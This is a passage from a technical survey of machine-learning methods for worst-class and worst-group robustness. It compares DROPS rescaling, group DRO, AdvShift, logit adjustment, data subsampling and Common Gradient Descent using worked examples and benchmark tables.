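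The simplified update is prone to such swings because it ignores the previous weights. An exponentiated-gradient update with γ = 0.5, starting from the round 1 weights, would have moved them only to 0.232, 0.303 and 0.465. The factor for C would have fallen from 5.11 to 4.65, and the image would have stayed in class C.

### Training frequencies and validation frequencies

Wei and colleagues use π̂ᵢ for the share of class i in the training set when they set up the problem, but for its share in the validation set when they describe the algorithm. Both shares estimate the same prior if the validation examples come from the same distribution as the training data, as their convergence theorem assumes. In their experiments on imbalanced classes, however, the validation set is balanced and the training set is not.

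The estimate of the class losses should use the validation share, since the average loss on class i is the sum of the losses on its validation examples divided by the number of those examples. Step 3 should use the training share, because the network's outputs contain the training prior and the division removes it.

Using the balanced validation shares in step 3 would cancel the correction for the training imbalance, since dividing every class by the same number changes no prediction. In the worked example, the factor for C in round 1 would be 2.5 times the factor for A instead of 15 times, and the image would stay in class A. Later rounds could not make up the difference, because even the plain correction for the training imbalance needs a factor for C six times that for A, and within a radius of 0.1 the weight on C always stays below four times the weight on A. The radius would then limit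 how much of the training imbalance the method can undo, which is not the radius's purpose.

The published code appears to use the right prior, since the example command sets "prior_type" to "train". Wang and colleagues instead divide by the average of the teacher's own predictions, because that average can differ from the label frequencies, especially after the probabilities are softened.

### The convergence bound

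The theorem concerns the average of the scorers from all rounds, f̄. Let n be the number of validation examples, m the number of classes and 𝓕 the set of all rescaled versions of the given model. With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the validation set, the robust loss of f̄, meaning its largest weighted loss over the priors within the radius, is at most

(lowest robust loss of any classifier) + O( √(log(m·|𝓕|/α)/n) + E‖η̂(x) − η(x)‖₁ )

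Here |𝓕| measures how varied the rescaled models are, and ‖η̂(x) − η(x)‖₁ is the sum over classes of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. The O notation omits constants.

The square-root term is the sampling error from measuring class losses on a finite validation set. It shrinks as n grows, and it should be modest for rescaling because the method fits only m − 1 ratios of factors, rather than the millions of weights in a network. The other term is the model error, the average distance between the network's probabilities and the true ones. More validation data does not reduce it, because DROPS never changes the network.

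The proof treats the three steps as a repeated game. Standard results on online optimisation show that small exponentiated-gradient steps on g, and gradient steps on λ, do nearly as well on average as the best fixed choices in hindsight. Step 3 is an exact best response if η̂ equals η, and otherwise has an error that depends on the gap between them. Together, these facts imply that averaging over the rounds gives a near-solution of the original problem. Wang and colleagues had proved a similar bound for distilled students. The main addition here is λ, which has to stay below a limit for the argument to work. That limit is inversely proportional to δ, because confining the weights to a small ball requires a large λ.

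The proof multiplies the model error by the largest possible loss and by Z, an upper bound on one divided by the rarest class's prior. With a hundred equally common classes, Z is 100. The squared-error loss on class probabilities can be at most 2. An average gap of 0.01 between predicted and true probabilities therefore adds 100 × 2 × 0.01 = 2 to the bound. That is as much as the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is empty. The bound includes Z because multiplying a rare class's predicted probability by a large factor also enlarges any error in it.

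The theorem also requires a sample size n of at least 8·Z·log(2m/α), so that the estimated class shares are reliable. For a hundred equally common classes and 95% confidence, that is about 6,600 examples. Wei and colleagues used a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, or 5,000. If the rarest of the hundred classes made up 0.1% of the data, the requirement would be about 66,000. These are sufficient conditions from a worst-case proof, and the method may work well even when they are far from met. The theorem therefore shows which quantities the result depends on, but gives no usable number for datasets of this kind.

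### Closeness to the true probabilities is more than calibration

A model can be calibrated in the usual sense and still have a large model error, although Wei and colleagues describe this error as a measure of calibration. For example, a model that always predicts the training priors is calibrated but useless. Rescaling doesn't help, because multiplying the same predictions by the same factors puts every image in the same class. If two classes are equally common and every image is unambiguous, this model predicts 0.5 for each class, while the true probabilities are 1 and 0. Its gap is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 on every image, so the bound rightly gives no useful guarantee for it.

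A small model error implies good calibration, but the converse does not hold, so excellent calibration on held-out data is no evidence that the bound is tight. Users also cannot measure the model error directly, because a labelled image shows which class occurred but not how probable it was.

In other cases the model error is too pessimistic. If a network predicts 1.5 times the true probability of some class on every image, one scaling factor removes the error, but the gap ‖η̂ − η‖₁ still includes it. The corresponding quantity in Wang and colleagues' bound compares η̂ᵢ(x), divided by its average over inputs, with ηᵢ(x) divided by πᵢ. Constant multiples cancel in that comparison, so the quantity is better suited to a method that rescales predictions by constants. It is still large for the model that always predicts the priors.

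Wang and colleagues' experiments give some support to choosing a starting model with accurate probabilities, even if another has better worst-class accuracy. On balanced CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy was 90.1% for a teacher trained for the worst class and 86.5% for a teacher trained in the ordinary way. But students trained for the worst class reached 90.9% when they learned from the ordinary teacher and only 85.1% when they learned from the other. On CIFAR-100, the students reached 43.0% and 27.6%, respectively. Training for the worst class pushes a model towards rescaled probabilities, which are less accurate estimates of the true ones.

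Those students also took their validation labels from the teacher. When Wang and colleagues used the true validation labels, the ordinary teacher's lead on CIFAR-10 shrank to two points, and on CIFAR-100 the robust teacher led by two. Post-shifting, which also fits to true labels, reached 88.6% from the ordinary teacher and 88.0% from the robust one on CIFAR-10, and 38.2% and 37.9% on CIFAR-100. Starting from a robust model therefore did not improve rescaling on these two datasets and harmed it only slightly.

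### Where practice departs from the theorem

The procedure in the theorem differs from the one Wei and colleagues used in their experiments on imbalanced classes.

| | Convergence theorem | DROPS in use |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | bounded, convex and proper | error rate of each class |
| Update of the weights | small exponentiated-gradient step | jump to uᵢ · exp(ℓᵢ/λ) |
| Result | average of the scorers from all rounds | one set of factors |
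| Validation set | distributed like the training data | balanced |
| Number of rounds | of the order of n | 25 in the example command |

The balanced validation set probably helps, because it has about 50 examples of each CIFAR-100 class, while a random sample from the imbalanced data would contain hardly any examples of the rarest classes.

Replacing a proper loss with the error rate has larger consequences. Suppose that all examples of class 0 look alike, that half of class 1 looks exactly like them, and that any priors are possible. With the logarithmic loss, the least favourable prior for class 1 is 55%, and the optimal scorer gives the ambiguous examples a 0.38 probability of belonging to class 1. With the error rate, the least favourable prior is 67%. Both classes can then have an error rate of one third, but only if the classifier assigns a randomly chosen third of the ambiguous examples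 to class 1. A classifier with fixed factors has to treat all the ambiguous examples alike, so it misclassifies either half of class 1 or all of class 0.

If DROPS ran on these data with error rates and a radius above 0.06, it would alternate between the two rules. Once the weight on class 1 passed two-thirds, class 0's error rate would jump from zero to 100%, and the next round would move the weight back. The jumps are smaller on real images, which are more varied, but they also occur because error rates are not convex in the predicted probabilities. Sion's theorem therefore no longer guarantees a solution among classifiers with fixed factors.

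The averaging in the theorem smooths out such swings. With two classes, the averaged scorer is still equivalent to a single threshold, because each round's rescaled probability rises with the original one. This equivalence to a single set of factors fails with three or more classes, because each round divides by a different total to make the probabilities sum to one, and that total depends on the image. The boundary between classes A and B therefore also depends on the probability of C. Wang and colleagues average the log-scores instead, which gives one factor per class, though they found that the scorer from the last round was sufficient in practice.

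The theorem's technical assumptions also exclude the usual choices, the KL divergence and the logarithmic loss. The theorem requires the divergence to change at a bounded rate as the weights change, but the slope of the KL divergence grows without limit as a weight approaches zero. The slope of the logarithmic loss also grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches zero. Both problems disappear if the weights and probabilities stay above some small positive number, so they are less serious than the change of loss.

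In practice, a user can compute the δ-worst accuracy on the validation set for every round's factors and keep the best factors, rather than rely on convergence. This takes little computation because the outputs are saved, but it brings back some of the danger of over-fitting. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Wei and colleagues treat the single ratio of factors as a hyperparameter, a setting that the user picks by trial. The theorem does not cover those experiments, because they measure accuracy on four groups but adjust only two classes. The corresponding theorem for groups requires factors that depend on the attribute.

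## The case for training against the worst case

DROPS adjusts the probabilities of an already trained network. The main competing methods introduce the adversary during training, when every parameter of the network can still change. The argument for them is that robustness has to be built into the network, because multiplying a classifier's outputs by constants doesn't stop it from relying on the background.

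### Group DRO

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst loss over a set of possible distributions. Sagawa and colleagues take the set to be all mixtures of known groups, which gives group DRO:

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g · ℓ_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, q for the group priors and ℓ_g(θ) for the average loss on the training examples of group g. There is no radius constraining q, so the adversary can put all the weight on one group, and the inner maximum is the largest group loss. Training requires a group label for every example, but the trained network does not need the attribute to make predictions.

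Measuring every group's loss before each update would take a pass over the whole training set. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight for each group and repeat three steps.

1. Draw a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the network's parameters, multiplied by the weight of that group.

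Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After ten draws from each, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69. Unlike DROPS, group DRO has no term that pulls the weights back towards a target prior, so the weights keep moving as long as the losses differ.

An earlier algorithm for the same objective put all the weight on the currently worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They use a smoother update and prove that, with a convex loss, the averaged parameters approach the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Training time with the smoother update differs from ordinary training time by less than 5%.

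### When the network fits every training example

A network with zero loss on every training example has zero loss in every group, whatever weights the adversary picks. The objective is then zero whether or not the network relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues tested how much this matters on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words such as "never". The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

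| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, default settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on parameter size | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With default settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues also describe little or no gain on Waterbirds, although their own figure rose by 17 points. The group weights may have influenced the Waterbirds network before its training loss vanished.

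The penalty in the second row adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. The usual multiple is 0.0001, and Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The network could then no longer fit every training image, so the training method determined which errors remained. On Waterbirds, ERM left errors in the smallest groups, and its worst-group accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to 35.7%. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Strong regularisation therefore harms the worst group under ERM and helps it under group DRO. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

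Even a regularised network generalises worse on small groups. In the penalised group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant chosen by trial. The best value on Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest group (56 waterbirds on land) and 0.03 to the loss for the largest (3,498 landbirds on land). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

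### AdvShift, the nearest relative of DROPS

Zhang and colleagues propose AdvShift, which retrains a classifier to be robust to changed class priors. As in DROPS, an adversary picks class priors π within a KL ball, but AdvShift centres the ball on the training frequencies p and uses the resulting loss to train all the network's parameters. If the training data are heavily imbalanced, a small ball around p does not contain equal priors.

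Each step begins with an ordinary batch of training examples. The algorithm weights the gradient of an example from class y by π(y)/p(y), updates the network and then updates the adversary:

π ← (π · p^α)^(1/(1+α)) · exp(η · class losses)

followed by division so that the priors sum to one. The exponent α is zero while π lies inside the ball and positive once it has left. Zhang and colleagues use α = 1 outside, which replaces π by the geometric mean of π and p before adding the effect of the losses. With two equally common classes and a radius of 0.1, an adversary at 80:20 has gone too far, and one such pull brings it back to 67:33.

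This has the same form as the exponentiated-gradient update in the theory of DROPS, except that DROPS adjusts the strength of the pull gradually, while AdvShift switches it on and off. The alternative is to project π exactly onto the ball after every step, but each projection took Zhang and colleagues more than a minute for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which would add up to about 69 days over 100,000 training steps. Because noisy losses inside an exponential can distort the weights badly, they also cap each class loss at 2 and add a small constant that keeps the adversary from putting all its weight on one class.

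The minimising weights in the definition of δ-worst accuracy take an exponential form. An example in an appendix to their paper appears to contradict this, but only because the numerical solver stopped short of the maximum expected loss. For three equally common classes with losses of 1, 2 and 4 and a radius of 0.01, the solver returned the weights 0.283, 0.322 and 0.395, which do not have the exponential form and give an expected loss of 2.507. The exponential weights 0.2844, 0.3180 and 0.3976 lie within the same radius and give a higher expected loss of 2.511.

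Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times with each method and measured the highest error over all class priors within a given divergence of the training frequencies. AdvShift lowered this error relative to ERM by about 8 points on the training images at large divergences, but by only about 2.5 points on the validation images. AdvShift worked best with a radius of 0.1, because smaller radii gave smaller improvements and larger ones made training unstable. A method that minimises the loss of the single worst class either adapted too slowly, and so behaved like ERM, or failed to train. On CIFAR-100, AdvShift again beat ERM, and the worst-class method matched AdvShift at large divergences.

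ImageNet's training classes are nearly balanced, so these gains do not come from correcting for rare classes. The three classes with the highest error (cassette player, maillot and water jug) all have the same number of training images. The Bayes correction to equal priors would leave such a classifier almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between training and validation grows with the radius, and that the radius used in training does not match the resulting robustness, even on the training set. In the CIFAR-100 results of DROPS, the radius similarly gave little fine control.

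### Training without group labels

Labelling every training image with its background or the sex of the person in it takes a lot of work. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids most of it. It trains a first network by regularised ERM, then trains a second network with more weight on the training examples that the first got wrong. This assumes that a network relying on the background will mostly misclassify images in which the background is misleading. The method needs group labels for at most a small validation set.

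The first stage can fail if its network overfits, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out. For example, the ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on Waterbirds classified all its training images correctly, so it would have left no misclassified images to upweight.

### What retraining can change and rescaling cannot

The best argument for retraining is that it can change the order in which a two-class model ranks its inputs, and rescaling cannot. Let B be +1 if a picture shows a waterbird and −1 if it shows a landbird, and let G be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. A network that has learned the score B + 2G gives a waterbird on land −1 and a landbird on water +1. The landbird ranks higher, so no single threshold classifies both correctly. A network that has learned 2B + G gives the same two pictures +1 and −1,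 and a threshold of zero classifies all four groups correctly. Rescaling the outputs by constants cannot turn the first score into the second. The first network can separate the classes only if the user knows the background at the time of use and sets a different threshold for each background.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, show the effect on artificial data with a majority and a minority subpopulation that have different class boundaries. A linear classifier trained by ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly. The same type of classifier trained by DRO reached 83% and 82%. Training can turn a linear boundary, while rescaling can only move it parallel to itself.

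A formula from Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, describes the same dependence for a linear classifier on top of learned features. In the usual case, where the minority groups do worst, the worst-group error is

Φ(½ · S − ½ · C)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how strongly the classifier's weights follow the spurious differences between groups, and C how strongly they follow the differences between classes. With C = 2, lowering S from 1.5 to 0.5 cuts the error from 40% to 23%. Their method, SCER, adds a penalty on S and a reward for C to the worst-group loss.

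The argument shows that output scaling can't correct some spurious correlations, but it doesn't show that the whole network has to be retrained, which its supporters sometimes need. ERM features can still contain the information about the bird even if the final classifier uses it poorly, and in that case refitting the last layer may be enough.

### Is it only a reweighted average?

Słowik and Bottou prove that every solution of a DRO problem over finitely many groups is a stationary point of some weighted average of the group losses, meaning a point where the gradient of that average is zero. This is because if no weighted average of the group gradients were zero, some direction would lower all the group losses at once, including the largest, and the point could not be a minimum. If the losses are convex, a stationary point is a minimum, so group DRO gives the same result as ERM on a suitably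 rebalanced training set.

With non-convex losses, the robust solution can differ from the one that minimizes a weighted average. Słowik and Bottou give the example of two groups with losses tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a tiny term that keeps w finite. At w = 0 both losses are 0.76, which is the best possible worst case. At w = 3 they are about 1.00 and −0.96, so their average is close to zero. Minimizing the equally weighted average moves w away from the robust solution, because w = 0 is a local maximum of that average. Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar case in which the worst loss is 0.6 with DRO and 1.0 with every reweighting.

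Słowik and Bottou doubt that this matters much in large networks, whose loss surfaces tend to be nearly flat in most directions, though they say that a definitive statement needs more evidence. In an earlier version, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), they also say that the usual DRO algorithms would not find such exceptional solutions anyway.

A better reply from supporters of DRO is that nobody knows the right weights beforehand, and finding them means solving the DRO problem. The obvious guess is to weight every group equally. Sagawa and colleagues tuned both this method and group DRO, and report the worst-group accuracies below. Standard deviations due to the size of the test groups are in brackets.

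| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, equal weights give most of the gain, and the remaining advantage of group DRO is not large compared with the uncertainty. On MultiNLI, equal weights do worse than ERM, and choosing the weights during training makes a difference of 13 points.

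Zhang and colleagues found that training on fixed adversarial class priors did worse than AdvShift, especially on easy classes. This gives only limited support for training against the worst case, because the fixed priors they tested were extreme. They were the priors that do most damage to an ERM model at divergences of 1, 2 and 3, whereas AdvShift worked best at a radius of 0.1. The experiment doesn't rule out that other fixed priors would work well.

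Słowik and Bottou also object to comparing raw losses. If one group's photographs come from a faulty camera, its loss stays high whatever the network does, and DRO raises the other groups' losses to reduce that one slightly. They propose subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that the same kind of model reaches when trained for that group alone. This is the regret criterion of Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, applied to groups. Training the separate models is also a useful first check, because if they are not good enough, no DRO solution will be.

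### When the adversary can reweight single examples

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, consider an adversary who can reweight individual examples within a divergence ball. They prove that when the loss is the error rate, the classifier that minimises the ordinary error also minimises the worst-case error, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. Each example has a loss of 0 or 1, so the adversary can do no better than move weight from the correctly classified examples to the misclassified ones. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error and rises with it. For a KL radius of 0.1, an ordinary error of 10% becomes a worst-case error of 26%, and 20% becomes 40%.

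Training uses smooth losses instead of the error rate, but the problem largely remains. Hu and colleagues show that, for common losses and a classifier that can represent any function, the robust solution makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For two-class models of limited capacity, a robust solution is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

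The result does not carry over to group DRO, AdvShift or DROPS, because their adversaries must reweight whole groups or classes. Suppose that 80% of the training examples belong to class 0. Classifier A gets 5% of class 0 and 35% of class 1 wrong, and classifier B gets 12% of each wrong. A has the lower ordinary error, 11% against 12%. An adversary who controls only the class priors can raise A's error to 35%, but B's stays at 12%, so the ranking reverses. The theorem is therefore a reason not to dispense with groups altogether. Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's excessive freedom, along with the losses used in classification, and propose limiting the shifts by assumptions about their structure.

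### Weights that lose their effect

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) shows that the problem of vanishing training loss also affects a broad family of methods that change the example weights during training. Part of its proof concerns linear models that can fit all their training data. If the weights settle at positive values, training still drives the loss to zero. The weights multiply errors that disappear, so they cannot determine which of the many perfectly fitting models is right.

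The standard reply to this objection is regularisation, and the results of Sagawa and colleagues show that it can work. Słowik and Bottou explain why by treating regularisation as if it replaced each training example with many slightly altered copies. A network cannot fit all the copies perfectly, so the group losses stay above zero and the weights matter again. On their account, however, plain rebalancing works about as well as DRO under the same conditions, so the success of regularised group DRO also strengthens the previous objection.

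DROPS instead avoids the difficulty by measuring its losses on validation images that the network has not fitted, so these losses do not vanish.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues give worst-group accuracies for seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift (another photograph dataset) and ColorMNIST (coloured handwritten digits). Resampling draws equally from all groups. LISA blends examples from different groups, PDE starts with part of the training data and gradually adds the rest, and ElRep penalises the size of the features in the final layer.

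| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 30.9 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 72.2 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.3 | 84.1 | 73.2 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| ElRep | 88.8 | 91.4 | 72.1 | 46.5 |
| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 73.6 |

Not all of these numbers are comparable. Park and colleagues took the first four rows, except the ColorMNIST figures, from one earlier benchmark. They took the Waterbirds and CelebA figures for PDE and ElRep from the papers that introduced those methods. The fairest comparison is therefore within the first four rows, where group DRO beats resampling by 0.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.6 on CelebA and ties with it on MetaShift, much as Słowik and Bottou would expect. PDE and ElRep do well on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the figures come from their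 own papers, but do worse than ERM on MetaShift, where Park and colleagues ran them.

Group DRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is also 13 points below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for it. Training and tuning can evidently affect results more than most differences between methods do. SCER has the highest figure in every column, tied with ElRep on CelebA, but it leads group DRO by about one point on MetaShift and half a point on ColorMNIST.

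Newer methods without training-group labels now match group DRO in reported accuracy. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much closer each training image's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It splits the images at the median of this margin and trains the network to behave consistently on both halves. It then refits the last layer of each saved version of the network on validation images with group labels and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy. Its reported worst-group accuracy averages 87.0%, against 83.9% for the next best method with the same access to labels. The figures for the other methods come from publications with different protocols, and part of ProME's gain may come from refitting the last layer.

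*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tests such methods under harsher conditions, with little data and very strong spurious correlations that are also present in the validation set. Methods that draw on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than the others. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds training images altered just enough to change the network's decision. It outperformed group DRO, among others, but Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to an already biased network so that all methods had the same starting point. The result is therefore weak evidence about group DRO used from the beginning of training.

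With so few minority examples in the validation set, they could not reliably choose settings or decide which version of a network to keep. This problem also matters for group DRO, whose penalty, stopping time and constant C have to be chosen in the same way. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues made these choices with a validation set far less skewed than the training set.

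## The case for aiming at balanced average accuracy

Aiming for equal priors is simpler than guarding against a range of priors, which requires choosing a radius for that range, or training against the worst group, which requires an adversary and careful regularisation. Supporters of equal priors consider them a good enough target. They argue that rare classes and groups have low accuracy mostly because they are rare, so a method that removes the effect of the training frequencies should raise the worst accuracy along with the average.

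Mean accuracy over classes counts every class equally, so the prediction that maximises it for an input x is the class y with the highest p(x|y). This rule does not depend on the class priors, so if p(x|y) stays fixed, the ideal classifier is the same whether the rarest class makes up 10% of the training data or 0.1%.

### Logit adjustment, after training or inside the loss

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, turn this rule into two methods. The first method leaves the network unchanged. With f_y(x) for the network's score for class y and π_y for that class's training share, it predicts the class with the highest

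f_y(x) − τ · log π_y

With τ = 1, subtracting τ·log π_y from the scores is the Bayes correction to equal priors, which picks the class with the highest p(x|y) if the network's probabilities are accurate. Other values of τ adjust for poor calibration, because the subtraction gives the same decisions as dividing the scores by τ and then applying the ordinary correction. If the network is over-confident, a τ above 1 shrinks the exaggerated gaps between its scores. In the earlier example of an over-confident network, the ordinary correction still picked the common class, but τ = 3.5 correctly gives the rare one.

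The second method puts the offset into the training loss:

−log [ exp(f_y(x) + τ·log π_y) / Σₖ exp(f_k(x) + τ·log π_k) ]

The network then predicts the class with the highest f_k(x), without any later correction. Suppose two classes have shares of 99% and 1%, τ is 1, and the network scores them equally. A rare-class example then has a loss of 4.61, and a common-class example has a loss of 0.01. To lower the loss on rare-class examples, the network has to score the rare class well above the common one on them.

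Training f with this loss is equivalent to training f_y + τ·log π_y with the ordinary loss and then subtracting the offset, so the two methods agree when the training problem is convex. In a neural network, the offset changes the course of training and can lead to a different solution.

Menon and colleagues warn against using both forms together, since the second correction would distort probabilities that are already balanced. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tests a similar double correction, combining logit adjustment with sampling that draws equally from all classes. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy was 47.2% with logit adjustment alone and 45.0% when the balanced sampling was added. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on the rare classes but fell by almost 14 on the common ones.

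Post-hoc logit adjustment is a special case of DROPS, the rule of Wei and colleagues. In logarithms, DROPS predicts the class with the highest f_y(x) + log(g_y/π_y). If the target is uniform over m classes and the radius is zero, the adversary can only choose g_y = 1/m, and the score becomes f_y(x) − log π_y − log m. The log m term is the same for every class, so the rule is logit adjustment with τ = 1.

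For other values of τ, the two rules agree when g_y is proportional to π_y^(1−τ). With training shares of 90% and 10%, setting τ to 1.5 is the same as correcting for priors of 25% and 75%. A τ above 1 can correct over-confidence or move the target towards rare classes, and one cannot tell which from the decisions. DROPS is more flexible because it can also favour a common class with a high loss.

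Menon and colleagues tested both forms on four image datasets with many rare classes. The table gives the balanced error, which is 100% minus the mean accuracy. The "best τ" rows use the best possible value of τ, so they show the most that tuning could achieve.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Weight normalisation, best τ | 21.5 | 58.8 | 49.4 | 34.1 |
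| Post-hoc adjustment, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Post-hoc adjustment, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Adjusted loss, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

At τ = 1, the post-hoc form lowers the error by 3.4 to 4.7 points without retraining. Building the offset into the loss lowers it by another 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 but by less than one point elsewhere.

Weight normalisation, the main post-hoc alternative, divides each class's score by a power of the length of its weight vector. It relies on rare classes having shorter vectors, which Menon and colleagues observed with one common optimiser but not with another. It also multiplies scores instead of probabilities, so a rare class with a negative score can never rank above a class with a positive one. Even so, it performs slightly better than post-hoc adjustment on ImageNet when each uses its best τ.

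Equal priors remove the effect of class frequency but not of class difficulty, so logit adjustment would do little for the hardest ImageNet classes in the study by Zhang and colleagues. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the assumption that p(x|y) is fixed is also harder to defend for rare classes, because a handful of training examples may represent the test images poorly. Priors estimated from class counts may be wrong too, and *Prior2Posterior* (2024) derives a correction that instead uses the prior the network has effectively learned.

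### Balancing groups by discarding data

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of a balanced target to groups. Its simplest method keeps all of the smallest group, draws a random subset of the same size from every other group, and trains by ERM on the result. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of about 163,000 on CelebA. In the remaining Waterbirds images, the background does not help predict the type of bird.

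The table compares this method with four others by worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
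| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group subsampling trails group DRO by 1.7 points on average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it is slightly ahead on average, and each pass over its smaller training set takes about a seventh of the time.

Group subsampling also depends less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues chose only among weakly regularised models, group subsampling lost 1.5 points on average and group DRO lost 10.3. Reweighting loses its effect once a network fits every example, but discarding examples changes what the network has to fit. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for maximum-margin linear classifiers trained on heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are fairly common, discarding examples until the groups are equal in size lowers the worst-group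 error.

Balancing the groups in MultiNLI means discarding about 96% of the data, even though negation words, which the network can use as a shortcut, appear in only about 7% of the training pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the harm from losing this data outweighs the benefit of removing a mild correlation, and that group DRO does better because it can correct the correlation more flexibly.

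ERM's figures on Waterbirds and CelebA are much higher here than those Sagawa and colleagues obtained with default settings. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, ERM lost 15.6 points on average, and group subsampling lost 10.4. Much of the apparent benefit of robust training can therefore come from using group labels to choose the model.

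### Following the gradient that helps every group

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, keep all the data and aim at the average loss over groups, each counted equally. Their algorithm, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), favours the group whose gradient does most to lower that average. To a first approximation, this is the group j with the highest

Σᵢ gᵢ · gⱼ

where gᵢ is the gradient of group i's loss. Suppose three groups have gradients of length 1 that point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The middle group scores 2.73 and the outer two score 2.37 each, so CGD gives most weight to the middle one, because a step in its direction also helps the others. If the gradients of different groups are at right angles, no group helps another, and the practical version of the update becomes that of group DRO.

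Piratla and colleagues show how aiming at the balanced average differs from focusing on the group with the highest loss. They created three groups and flipped 20% of the training labels in one of them. Group DRO trained only on the noisy group because the flipped labels kept its loss high, while CGD spread its weight across groups. The worst-group test loss was 0.35 for Group DRO and 0.25 for CGD.

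On real data, CGD's worst-group accuracy was 88.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 85.0% and 86.1% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, group DRO was half a point ahead. Aiming at the average can therefore do at least as well for the worst group as aiming at that group directly. The theory is weaker than these results because it guarantees only that CGD approaches a stationary point of the average loss. CGD also uses group DRO's extra term for small groups, C/√n_g, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the balanced target.

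### Refitting the last layer

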